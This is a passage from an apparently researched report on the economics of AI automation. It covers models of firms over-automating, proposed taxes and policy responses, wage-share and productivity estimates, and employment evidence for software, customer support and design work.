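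Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas build their model on this gap. Each automated task saves a firm *s* and reduces the combined sales of all *N* firms by ℓ. A firm starts to automate if *s* is greater than ℓ/*N*, that is, if *N* exceeds the threshold N\* = ℓ/*s*. In the example, N\* is 0.5, so even a monopoly would automate some tasks.

Firms automate the easiest tasks first, and *k* measures how quickly the cost of fitting AI into the work rises as they automate more. Each firm automates a share (*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k* of its tasks. The ten firms' combined profit would be highest if each automated a smaller share, (*s* − ℓ)/*k*. The table uses the paper's illustrative values, with *k* equal to the wage, and is based on an assumed $600,000 a week in spending by other customers.

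| | No automation | Best for the firms jointly | What each firm chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks automated | 0% | 35% | 66.5% |
| Weekly sales of all ten firms | $1,100,000 | $977,500 | $867,250 |
| Weekly profit per firm | $10,000 | $16,125 | $11,164 |
| Workers' weekly income | $1,000,000 | $755,000 | $534,500 |

The firms can foresee all of this and still automate, because each firm's best choice is the same whatever the others do. If all ten agreed to stop automating at 35%, a firm that broke the agreement would earn about $5,000 more a week.

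Profits in the example stay slightly above their starting level. If AI cost $400 a week instead of $300, each firm's profit would be $8,164, less than if nobody had automated. Cheaper AI therefore makes the trap less harmful to owners, although it leads firms to replace more workers.

Output doesn't shrink in this model, because the firms make the same quantity of goods throughout and cut prices until they sell everything. At 66.5% automation, their prices are 21% lower but workers' income is 47% lower, so workers can afford about a third less of the firms' products. The usual reply, that automation lowers prices and so lets people buy more, therefore doesn't hold for workers in this model. The paper warns of "boundless productivity and zero demand", but its model shows only that sales and profits fall in money terms. Output would fall only if something stopped prices and wages from adjusting.

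A stronger objection is that displaced workers could find new jobs. If they recovered all their lost income, ℓ would be zero and firms would automate the right amount. If they moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little. But Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that workers displaced in the past have had large, lasting losses of earnings. They also consider falling wages, which slow automation by making people cheaper relative to AI. This doesn't remove the gap between what a firm saves and what its competitors lose.

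### A tax on each automated task

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax of ℓ(1 − 1/*N*) on each automated task, equal to the sales that the firm's competitors lose. In the example, the tax is $315 a week and would make each firm stop automating at 35%. Government could spend the revenue on retraining. If displaced workers then found better jobs, both ℓ and the tax would shrink.

An ordinary profit tax doesn't have this effect, because the choice that earns the most before tax also earns the most after it. A universal basic income doesn't change firms' choices either, since it adds the same amount to sales however much they automate. Scott, in *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs*, accepts the paper's core idea but disputes its conclusion about basic income. The paper's result concerns only the incentive to automate, and a basic income would still support consumer spending,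 which matters more if the worry is a slump.

The tax would be hard to apply because a tax authority would have to count automated tasks, and the count depends on how broadly it defines a task. Firms might also move the work abroad. The example also makes the unrealistic assumption that workers spend half their income on one industry. If they spent 1%, the tax would be only $6.30, because nearly all the lost spending would fall on other industries. Covering the whole loss would require an economy-wide tax.

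The 35% target also maximises the firms' profits, at the expense of customers, who would pay 13% more for the same goods than without the tax. Workers in the example would still gain, because their income would be 41% higher.

### Two stable outcomes in one region

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, each firm automates regardless of what its competitors do. Banerjee and Wang instead study local service firms, such as law offices and design studios, whose best choice depends on what the other firms do. All of these firms already use AI. Compared with a firm that automates, one that keeps its full team can charge more for better work and pays its AI supplier a smaller share of each sale, but it has a larger payroll to cover even when business is slow.

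In an invented case, a full team costs $100,000 a month, and AI can replace 48% of it. AI fees take 10% of sales at a firm with a full team and 30% at an automated firm. Clients from outside the region spend $200,000 at each firm, and local workers spend half their wages on the firms' services. The table shows one firm's monthly profit.

| | The others keep their teams (sales of $250,000) | The others automate (sales of $226,000) |
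|---|---|---|
| This firm keeps its team | $125,000 | $103,400 |
| This firm automates | $123,000 | $106,200 |

This firm earns more by doing what the others do, whether they keep their teams or automate. Both outcomes are therefore stable, but every firm earns $18,800 less if they all automate than if they all keep their teams.

The gain from keeping a team is κ*M* minus the payroll that automation would save, where *M* is the firm's sales and κ is the extra share of sales that an automated firm pays for AI (20% in this case). When wages are fixed and the firms' owners live elsewhere, both outcomes are stable if the share of the team that AI replaces is between κ*q*/(1 + κμ) and κ*q*. Here *q* is sales divided by payroll when every firm keeps its team (2.5), and μ is the share of income that workers spend on local services (0.5). The range is about 45% to 50% in this case. Every firm keeps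 its team if the share is below the range and automates if it is above. Banerjee and Wang don't estimate the range for any real region.

Expectations matter because firms can reorganise only occasionally. A firm that expects its neighbours to cut staff also expects lower sales until it can next reorganise, so it cuts too. From the same starting point, firms that expect a recovery may rebuild their teams. Banerjee and Wang propose that automated firms pay firms that keep their teams. Similarly, carmakers in China and California that sell too few electric cars buy credits from those that sell more. The payments between firms would stop once every firm had rebuilt its team, whereas the tax in *The AI Layoff Trap* would have to continue as long as displaced workers lost income.

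Re-employment makes the region less likely to get stuck, provided that people spend their new wages locally. Flexible wages also narrow the range in which both outcomes are stable. Local ownership of the firms can widen it, because the AI fees leave the region whoever owns the firms. This last result depends on the AI supplier being outside the region. The model therefore suits a town, or a country that imports its AI, better than the United States or the world as a whole, where the fees become income within the same economy.

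### A simulated threshold for Australia

Occhipinti, Prodan and colleagues (2024), in *The recessionary pressures of generative AI*, propose an economy-wide threshold for the ratio of AI capital to labour. Small increases in the ratio make workers more productive, lower prices and raise demand. They argue that beyond some point, job losses cut household income, weaker demand leads to more job losses, and the economy keeps contracting unless government intervenes.

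A companion paper, *In the Shadow of Smith's Invisible Hand* (Occhipinti, Hynes and colleagues, 2024), simulates the idea with Australian data. Capital per hour worked in Australia grew by 1.8% a year from 1995 to 2023. The simulation raises that rate and compares the results in mid-2050 with a baseline that keeps it at 1.8%. The second column of the table is calculated from the growth rates, and the other results are medians.

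| Yearly growth in capital per hour | Capital per hour in 2050, as a multiple of 2023 | Fall in what the average person can buy | Rise in people without enough work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.9 | 8% | 37% |
| 7% | 6.2 | 21% | 98% |
| 10% | 13.1 | 28% | 137% |

The threshold depends on how fast new jobs appear. With growth of 7% a year and six times the usual rate of job creation, people can at first buy more than in the baseline, but later less. At 11% growth, which the study treats as equivalent to AI replacing a quarter of current work, job creation would have to rise at least 10.8-fold to prevent a decline over 20 years. The study's stated purpose was to show that a threshold is plausible, not to locate it.

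The starting values for population, employment and capital come from official statistics, but some of the most important relationships in the model are judgements. One of these largely determines how much lower prices can help. The model assumes that doubling productivity lowers prices by only about 11%, that prices can never fall by more than 20%, and that the fall applies to half of people's spending. Lower prices can therefore raise purchasing power by at most 11%, however productive AI becomes. If competition made companies pass more of their savings on to customers, the threshold would be higher or might disappear.

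The simulation also leaves out the vicious circle it is meant to support, because none of the published equations makes lower spending cause further job losses. The number of people who lose work depends instead on capital per hour, which grows at a rate the researchers choose. The results show how much poorer people would become if AI replaced labour this quickly and few new jobs appeared, but they can't show a self-reinforcing recession.

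### What owners do with their gains

All these results depend on where the saved wages go. In the ten-firm example, the problem disappears if owners spend at least half of their gains on the firms' products, the same share that workers spend.

Wealthy people spend much less of a gain than that. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, cites a Federal Reserve estimate that the top fifth of US earners spend 0.8 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, while everyone else spends 7.5 cents. He calculates that a dollar of AI gains in the stock market adds about 1.6 cents to consumer spending, because the richest households own most shares.

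Even if shareholders spend only 1.6 cents of each dollar they gain, a $10 trillion rise in the value of shares would add $160 billion to spending. EconoTimes' *AI Investment Pullback Could Slow U.S. Consumption Through Falling Stock Values* (2026) reports an estimate that stock-market wealth accounted for about half of the 2% growth in US consumption in 2025. Spending from stock gains is less dependable than spending from wages, because a fall in share prices could reverse it.

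Owners can also invest what they don't spend, which creates demand for builders, electricians and equipment. According to Bayraktar, US data-centre investment grew at an annual rate of more than 22% in the first quarter of 2026. But part of that demand goes to foreign suppliers, and firms have little reason to keep building if they expect their customers to have less money.

### Interest rates and public spending

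When demand is weak, a central bank normally cuts interest rates to encourage borrowing and investment. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) uses a simulation to show how much these cuts could matter. In the simulation, automation raises capital's share of income from 40% to 43% and increases what the economy could produce by 10%.

If the central bank holds the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) where it was, output ends up about 7% lower. Owners' spending and investment don't increase, so total capital income stays the same. Automation raises that income's share of output from 40% to 43%, so output must shrink to 40/43 of its former level. If the central bank instead keeps everyone employed, the same automation produces a boom, and workers' consumption falls at first but eventually rises above its starting level.

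Fornaro and Wolf call their calibration "highly speculative", and they don't predict a slump. In their model, the same amount of automation can lead to growth or a slump, depending on how the central bank responds. A central bank that did nothing during a long rise in unemployment would be unusual, so the 7% fall is better read as the result of a failed policy response than as a forecast.

The central bank's response could fail in two ways. First, keeping everyone employed may require lower real wages. Employers rarely cut pay in money terms, so prices would have to rise instead, and the central bank might have to choose between inflation and unemployment. Second, weak consumption could later push the interest rate needed for full employment below zero, and central banks can't cut rates much further than that. Fornaro and Wolf recommend employment subsidies or cuts in labour taxes, which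 make workers cheaper to employ and support their incomes.

Occhipinti, Prodan and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that people who think their job losses are permanent may save any tax cut, and that firms may not invest even at low interest rates. Both are possible, but neither would stop a government from hiring people or buying goods itself. Funding this is a more serious constraint, because tax revenue falls along with wages.

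### Warning signs

Falling profits during mass layoffs would be the clearest sign of the trap that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe, because technology that cuts costs normally raises profits. They expect the problem to be worst in industries with many competing firms and capable AI, and suggest looking at customer support, software services and the back offices of financial companies. Job cuts at one company, such as Salesforce's in support, aren't enough evidence, since the theory concerns sales lost across a whole industry. An ordinary recession also reduces profits and jobs, so the evidence would be more convincing if both fell first where firms had automated most.

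The layoffs haven't happened on that scale. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists had seen no "AI-driven layoff wave" by November 2026. They expect nearly full employment through 2027, with little hiring and few dismissals, and a larger effect from AI after that.

The ratio of AI capital to labour, which Occhipinti and colleagues want governments to monitor, is a weaker sign. It rises whenever companies build data centres, even if nobody loses a job.

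Workers' share of income is more informative. Bayraktar reports that it was 54.1% in the United States in the first quarter of 2026. Real hourly pay fell 0.5% that quarter, although productivity had risen 2.9% over the year. These figures are consistent with income moving from workers to owners, but one quarter is too short to establish a trend, and higher inflation can also reduce real pay.

Bayraktar combines such data into an index of whether automation is helping or hurting, and puts the United States close to the boundary, slightly on the harmful side. For each dollar of AI gains, he adds 1.6 cents of spending by shareholders and 0.5 cents from a general rise in pay, then subtracts 2.5 cents of wages lost by exposed workers, which leaves about −0.4 cents. He assumed both wage figures, and other plausible values give results from −1.9 to +1.6 cents, so the index can't yet be used to tell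 whether automation is helping or hurting the country.

Automation would be more likely to shrink the economy after a fall in the stock market than during the present boom. *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?* (Rosalsky, 2026) describes research on past recessions suggesting that downturns can speed up automation. Shareholders would then cut their spending while firms replaced more workers, even if AI itself had not improved.

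## How much would automating these three fields change the whole economy?

Software developers, customer service representatives and designers together earn about 3.9% of US wages. In these fields, AI has probably automated work worth between 0.1% and 0.8% of all US wages, which is too little to show up in national productivity figures. Even fully automating all three fields would probably raise US output by only a few per cent.

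### The three fields' share of jobs and wages

*Occupational Employment and Wages* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) gives the latest official figures, based on a survey of US employers. In May 2025, the US had 155.5 million employees earning a mean wage of $69,770, which makes a national wage bill of about $10.8 trillion. Each occupation's wage bill in the table is its employment multiplied by its mean wage.

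| Field | Employees | Mean wage | Wage bill | Share of jobs | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers and programmers | 1.78 million | $146,000 | $260 billion | 1.1% | 2.4% |
| Customer service representatives | 2.60 million | $47,000 | $121 billion | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| Designers | 0.46 million | $86,000 | $39 billion | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| All three | 4.83 million | $87,000 | $420 billion | 3.1% | 3.9% |

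The design row leaves out florists and people who arrange shop displays, who together make up more than a third of the 550,190 people the bureau calls designers. It adds 113,330 web and digital interface designers, whom the bureau counts with software workers. Using the bureau's category unchanged would lower design's share of wages from 0.36% to 0.32%.

Software has fewer workers than customer support but more than twice the wage bill. About 5% of the people in the software row are programmers, who mainly write and test code. The rest are developers, who also work out what the software should do.

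### The automated share of all wages

Nobody has measured how much of each field AI has automated nationwide, so the next table uses assumptions. Its high values are at or near the top of the range that the evidence supports for each field.

| Field | Assumed automated share, low | Assumed automated share, high | Automated wages, low | Automated wages, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 3% | 20% | $7.8 billion | $51.9 billion |
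| Customer support | 5% | 25% | $6.0 billion | $30.2 billion |
| Design | 2% | 10% | $0.8 billion | $3.9 billion |
| Total | | | $14.6 billion | $86.1 billion |
| Share of all US wages | | | 0.13% | 0.79% |

The high case is generous because it assumes that American employers, including those that barely use AI, have on average automated a fifth of their developers' work and a quarter of their customer support. Software affects the result most. Another 10 percentage points of automation there would add 0.24% of all wages, compared with 0.04% for design.

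Workers receive a little over half of the value US businesses produce. If the people whose tasks AI took over now do other work of equal value, the automation in the table has raised output by between 0.07% and 0.4%. That gain has built up over several years, and employers' spending on AI reduces it.

If AI fully automated all three fields, it would be doing work that now accounts for 3.9% of wages, or about 2% of output. Even if AI's work were free and unlimited, the bottleneck formula from the growth models gives a one-off rise in output of about 1% to 4%. The size of the rise depends on how tightly tasks constrain one another and on whether displaced workers find other jobs. Spread over ten years, the rise would add 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth.

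The effect on employment could be much more visible. If none of the 4.8 million people in these jobs found other work, the US unemployment rate would rise by roughly three percentage points, as much as it has in some recessions.

### What the calculation leaves out

Counting by job title misses people in other occupations who also write code, answer customers and make graphics. Adding software testers, web developers, computer help-desk staff, architects and architectural drafters raises the three fields' share of wages from 3.9% to 4.7%. The larger omission is work that takes up a small part of many other jobs, such as a marketing manager's slides or a shop assistant's emails to customers. As an illustration, if everyone else spent 5% of their working time on such tasks, these would account for another 4.8% of wages, more than the three fields. The official survey also excludes self-employed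 people, including many freelance designers.

A developer's salary pays for meetings, training new colleagues and dealing with suppliers as well as coding, so automating all the work it covers would take more than a coding agent.

A US wage bill doesn't include work that American companies buy abroad. Suppose an American company pays $1 million a year for a call centre in Manila and replaces it with an American AI service that costs $300,000. No US wages disappear, the company saves $700,000 and the United States imports less. The lost wages are in the Philippines, where support work could be a much larger part of the economy than in the United States.

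The calculation also treats the amount of work as fixed, but lower prices can increase demand enough to raise employment. If AI does half the work on each software change and an online shop responds by ordering three times as many changes, its developers work 50% more hours.

Software can also change how other industries work. A hospital might commission a scheduling system that used to be too expensive, and its nurses might then spend less time waiting for patients. If cheaper software made everyone outside the three fields 4% more productive, the gain would be worth about as much as the three fields' combined wage bill. This is the best reason to think that automating coding could matter far more than its share of wages suggests, but the effect depends on other industries finding uses for the extra software.

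### Productivity growth

If AI had already transformed the economy, labour productivity (output per hour worked) should be growing unusually fast. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), revised on 8 December, shows that it grew 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The annualised rate for that quarter alone was 4.9%, the highest since 2020, but quarterly figures are volatile.

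National productivity figures also change a lot between releases. In November, Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported the first estimate of the quarterly rate, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave the first estimate for the year. The yearly figure was revised up by 0.3 percentage points in a month. That revision is three-quarters the size of the 0.4% that AI could have added to output in these three fields in the high case, so the national figures can't confirm or rule out automation on this scale.

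Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. Output per hour is now about 5% higher than it would have been at the earlier rate. But the recent growth rate is close to the average since 1947, which is 2.2%.

The timing also counts against AI as the main cause. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, three years into the period of faster productivity growth. Four Federal Reserve economists conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) that the rise mostly reflects things that happened before generative AI spread. They find that AI's effect has been small so far, partly because most firms don't use it intensively or at all. They finished most of their analysis in June, so it doesn't cover the strong third quarter.

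Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, told the Chinese business outlet Yicai in July that AI may have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019 (冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*, "Has AI really raised productivity?"). That is about a tenth of the extra 5%. His estimate is an informed judgement that covers every use of AI in every occupation, including uses that only make people faster. If it is right, automation in the three fields is probably well below the high case, which would account for most of the half point by itself, unless losses elsewhere have hidden some of the gains.

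Furman thinks there are such losses. He says some firms have hired people to work out how to use AI but have not yet benefited, which lowers their productivity. Most firms have not adopted it on any scale, and perhaps 10% have learned to use it well and gained a lot. Economists call this pattern, in which results get worse before they get better, a J-curve. Furman expects productivity to grow by around 2.5% a year, while some people in Silicon Valley hope for 10%.

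The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson is more optimistic. He argued in February that the United States was moving into the rising part of the J-curve, after productivity growth had doubled in 2025 (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, disagrees. He told Yicai that labour productivity growth in 2024 and 2025 did not come from total factor productivity, which by his calculation had fallen in 2026.

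Mihov also said that labour productivity growth had slowed in 2026, but the third-quarter figures have made that claim out of date. His main argument could still hold. A company that gives its staff more equipment usually gets more output per hour, even if it uses labour and equipment no more efficiently than before. So much money is going into computers that faster growth in output per hour does not by itself show that AI has made the economy more efficient.

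Researchers have tried to isolate AI's effect in two other ways, and neither has produced a firm number. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* uses the industry data behind US GDP, which have no separate line for AI. In its main model, AI raises productivity and reduces the inputs that industries need. The results are less robust in a second model with different assumptions about when AI became widespread. AI spread gradually, so an estimate that changes with the assumed start date is weak evidence of its effect.

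The other approach is to survey managers, as Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) did in *AI, Productivity, and Work* for the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond. Many of the typical US firms they surveyed had adopted AI, but few used it deeply. Executives perceived larger productivity gains than were measured, much as the developers in METR's study overestimated how much time AI had saved them. The gains seemed to come mainly from new products and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. If so, a calculation based on saved wages would miss much of what AI does for these firms.

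Workers' share of business output, however, has fallen sharply, to 52.7% in the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is the lowest since the series began in 1947 and 1.4 percentage points below Bayraktar's first-quarter figure, a drop equivalent to about 2.6% of workers' income. Even in the high case, the work AI has automated in the three fields amounts to less than a third of that drop, so most of it must have other causes, which may include AI's effects elsewhere and revisions to the data.

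### The effect of building data centres

AI has had a clearer effect on GDP through spending on construction and equipment. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not the AI it runs ever replaces any work, so this effect is little evidence of automation. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates the effect separately from any productivity gains.

The United States is spending about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on data centres and the computers and communications equipment in them. That is twice the combined annual wages of the three fields. Furman used the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to compare the actual economy with one in which this spending had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, spending exceeded that trend by 1.3% of GDP.

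| | Change in GDP | Change in unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres alone | +0.3% | −0.1 points |
| Data centres and the stock market boom | +0.6% | −0.3 points |

The effect is much smaller than the spending because the United States imports most of the equipment. Furman assumes that 75% of the extra spending goes on imports, which don't add to US GDP. Trade data suggest the share could be higher, which would make the effect smaller still. Higher demand also leads the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates, which discourages other investment, such as housing.

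These figures exclude the productivity gains from using AI. Furman believes these gains have begun, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large". The boom could also end without any change in what AI can do. In the same model, losing both the data-centre spending and the stock market gains would reduce growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second.

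Furman stresses that this is one model among many. Still, the comparison is useful for reading headlines about AI and growth, because the construction and stock market effects together are larger than the entire high-case gain from automation in the three fields.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

Employment data broken down by occupation and age can reveal changes that national totals hide. The best-known study of this kind is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), updated in August. It uses anonymised records from ADP, a payroll company, for a fixed set of firms that together have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. It ranks occupations by exposure to AI and follows employment in each age group until June 2026.

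They find no sign of widespread job losses. Employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The difference is concentrated among people aged 22 to 25, whose employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in less exposed ones. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

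By the method that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen now use, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% a year later. The November 2025 version of their *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025) reported a decline of 16%, but that figure isn't comparable with the 19% because it came from a more complex statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm.

The decline came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, rather than from dismissals or resignations. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where they mostly use it as an aid. This pattern is consistent with automation causing the decline, but the classification relies on Anthropic's conversation records, which are a poor measure of how much of a job AI does.

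The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. Rising rates are an obvious alternative explanation, because they hit some AI-exposed industries hard at about the time ChatGPT appeared, but the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. It also remains when the researchers account for remote work, or when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, so over-hiring at technology companies during the pandemic can't explain all of it.

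Other checks weaken the case that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when the researchers compare occupations with similar levels of education, and some of the differences between exposed and less exposed occupations began before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, perhaps because the ADP sample includes too many large firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and don't claim to have measured what AI caused.

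The newest study on the other side is Fairlie and Wu (2026), *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*. It uses the US government's monthly household survey to track unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 through the summer of 2026. Most new graduates look for work in the summer, when their unemployment rate is normally almost two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. If AI had made it much harder to find a first job, the effect should have been easiest to see in those months.

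Fairlie and Wu found no unusual rise in graduate unemployment compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking for one raised the rate by nearly two points in general, but they still found no significant increase in 2026.

The two studies can both be right. A graduate who would have become a programmer in 2021 may now sell insurance. She would be missing from the payroll study's count of young workers in exposed occupations but would still count as employed in the household survey. The household survey also covers far fewer young graduates than ADP's records, so it could miss a small increase in unemployment. Together the studies suggest that AI may have changed which jobs young people get without leaving many more of them unemployed.

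It is also unclear why young workers would be affected first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace knowledge learned from books and courses more easily than knowledge learned from experience. But in Brynjolfsson's earlier field study of customer support, an AI assistant helped novices most, which should make them more attractive to employers. The main model in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* likewise associates AI with a shift towards younger and less educated workers. These findings may differ because assistants help beginners, while agents that finish simple tasks alone remove the work beginners used to do.

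### Jobs and vacancies in the three fields

Customer support is the field with the clearest fall in employment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2024) counted 2.9 million customer service representatives in May 2023, compared with 2.6 million two years later, a fall of about 10%. The employer survey reacts slowly, because each estimate combines three years of responses, but a separate household survey shows a similar fall. FRED's *Employed full time*, a data series published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives these yearly figures:

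| Year | Full-time customer service representatives |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,863,000 |
| 2022 | 2,097,000 |
| 2023 | 2,157,000 |
| 2024 | 1,936,000 |
| 2025 | 1,928,000 |

Full-time employment fell by 11% between 2023 and 2025, reversing about three-quarters of its 16% rise over the previous two years. Almost all of the fall came in 2024, when AI agents were much weaker, and employment barely changed in 2025 as they improved. The size of the fall is consistent with the 5% to 25% automation assumed above, but the overall pattern fits a correction after over-hiring at least as well. AI could still have stopped employment from recovering.

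For software, some evidence comes from the wider information and communications technology sector. Ma quotes Stephen Brown of the forecasting firm Capital Economics, who said the sector's output rose in the third quarter of 2025 while its employment fell. Brown thinks earlier job cuts were probably a correction after the pandemic, but because the cuts continued while the sector was booming, he concludes that AI is contributing a lot to productivity.

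According to Carollo and colleagues, companies that produce AI models now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. Some of the sector's growth therefore comes from selling AI, which weakens Brown's argument because an industry can sell much more of a popular product without needing many more developers. Mihov accepts that AI may have affected programming jobs, but he calls the AI explanation for layoffs at large technology companies an excuse for having hired too many people. An executive whose company had blamed AI for its cuts told him that it was "right-sizing".

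Job vacancies are hard to use as an early warning of AI's effect on employment. The official US survey of job openings classifies them by industry, not occupation, so we can't use it to count openings for developers, support agents or designers. Advertisements on job sites do name the occupation, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI leads employers to post more jobs that they have less intention of filling. Payroll records avoid that problem because they track people actually starting work, and they show that hiring of young people into occupations exposed to AI has slowed.

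Design is the hardest of the three fields to follow in national data. The 2025 survey counted 197,830 graphic designers on employers' payrolls, but that figure doesn't change when a business stops buying posters from freelancers. The decline in small commissions on Upwork could therefore continue for years before it appeared in official employment statistics.

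## Do results in these three fields predict automation elsewhere?

Results in software, customer support and design are a fair guide to how well AI will handle written tasks in other fields, but a much worse guide to how much work employers will hand over to it. In one large study, experienced workers accepted AI's answers to written tasks from construction and healthcare more often than its answers to tasks from computing. However, little construction work is written, and mistakes in nursing can cause irreversible harm.

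### Why other fields might follow

Coding, customer support and design agents run on the same kind of general model. When the model improves, all three uses tend to improve, and so should uses in fields that have hardly tried it. Scores also rise quickly. The best agent's success rate on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixfold in nine months.

On this view, software, support and design are simply the earliest adopters. Programmers build AI tools and try them on their own work first, and support departments already had chat windows, written policies and digital order records. Other fields would catch up as they organized their records and suppliers built products for them.

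### Why these fields might be unusually easy

The argument that these results don't predict automation elsewhere starts from features the three fields mostly share: the work is digital, somebody can often check or redo it easily, and errors rarely do lasting harm. The table compares the three fields with nursing, construction and management on these features, based on rough judgements about typical work in each field.

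| Field | Digital? | How easy is it to check? | What does a mistake cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Almost all | Automatic tests catch many faults, but not poor design | Usually little, because developers can restore the earlier version |
| Customer support | Almost all | Easy if the order and the policy settle the matter | Usually little, because the shop can correct a refund |
| Design | Mostly | Easy for a poster, hard for a 3D model | Little until someone prints or builds it |
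| Nursing | Partly, such as notes and care plans | Often requires examining the patient | Sometimes permanent injury or death |
| Construction | Mostly not | Requires a site visit, before the next layer covers the work | Expensive rebuilding, and sometimes injury |
| Management | Mostly | Slow, because results take months and have many causes | Anything from a wasted meeting to a failed company |

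The cost of a mistake determines how reliable AI has to be. Suppose an AI agent saves an online shop $1 in wages on each refund request, and a wrong refund costs the shop $30. The agent is worth using if it makes fewer than one extra mistake per 30 requests. Suppose AI also saves a hospital $1.50 of a nurse's time on each dose calculation, and a wrong dose costs an average of $10,000 in treatment and compensation. The hospital would lose money if AI made more than one extra mistake per 6,700 or so calculations, so an agent with 99% accuracy could save the shop money and still be too unreliable for the hospital.

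Easy checking also helps AI companies train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and the training process strengthens whatever led to success, so there must be a way to recognise success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which retells an MIT Technology Review article, explains that this works well for code and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. If so, some of the rapid progress in programming comes from easy checking, which management lacks.

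In design, AI does well at posters and badly at connected sets of drawings and 3D models, although both are digital. This difference fits the idea that checking matters, but doesn't prove it, because the drawings are also harder to make.

### What workers thought of AI's answers

A better test is to evaluate the same models' work across many occupations, as Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) did at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They selected O\*NET tasks on which GPT-4 judged that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They wrote up to two concrete examples of each task, had five of 41 models answer each example, and asked people with experience of the work to rate the answers from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 meant that the answer met the minimum requirements and a manager could use it without edits.

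The July 2026 version of the study covers 6,648 tasks and more than 60,000 ratings. Across all models, 60% of answers were at least minimally sufficient, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better.

The next table gives results for the occupational groups that contain the six fields. The first column of figures comes from the March version of the study. The last column is the product of the other two, a rough measure of how many of a group's tasks a language model might handle.

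| Group of occupations | Tasks where AI could save at least 10% of the time | Answers usable without edits | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 94% | 55.6% | 52% |
| Office and administrative support | 81% | 63.9% | 52% |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 71% | 57.4% | 41% |
| Healthcare practitioners, including nurses | 62% | 64.9% | 40% |
| Construction and extraction | 18% | 68.4% | 12% |
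| Management | 91% | 56.0% | 51% |

The models' success doesn't depend on the features that make software unusual. They did slightly worse on computing tasks than on written tasks from nursing or construction, though the computing tasks were longer on average. This supports the view that general models carry over to new fields. But the figures for construction support the opposing view, because most construction work involves no text that a model could write.

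AI does about as well on managers' written tasks as on programmers', so the two groups would be about equally exposed if success at such tasks decided how much work employers automated. But computing accounts for a far larger share of Claude conversations than of US jobs, so something other than this kind of capability must be limiting use elsewhere.

The last column is far too high to use as an estimate of automation. Writing is only part of many of the tasks, so a good answer may still leave a nurse with most of the work. The researchers also put all the necessary information in the prompt, and gathering it is often the hard part of a real job. In *How will AI automation hit*, Murray quotes Mertens warning that the success rates don't mean the same share of tasks can or should be automated today.

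The ratings may also be too generous for long tasks. The models had to answer in no more than 700 words, even for tasks that would take a person several days. A rater reading a short, fluent plan for a three-day job can't easily tell what would go wrong if somebody followed it.

### The forecasts for 2029 and 2030

Success rates in the MIT data rose by about 8 to 10 percentage points a year. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so its averages are out of date. If the trend has continued, the best models of late 2026 would succeed on nearly 80% of these tasks.

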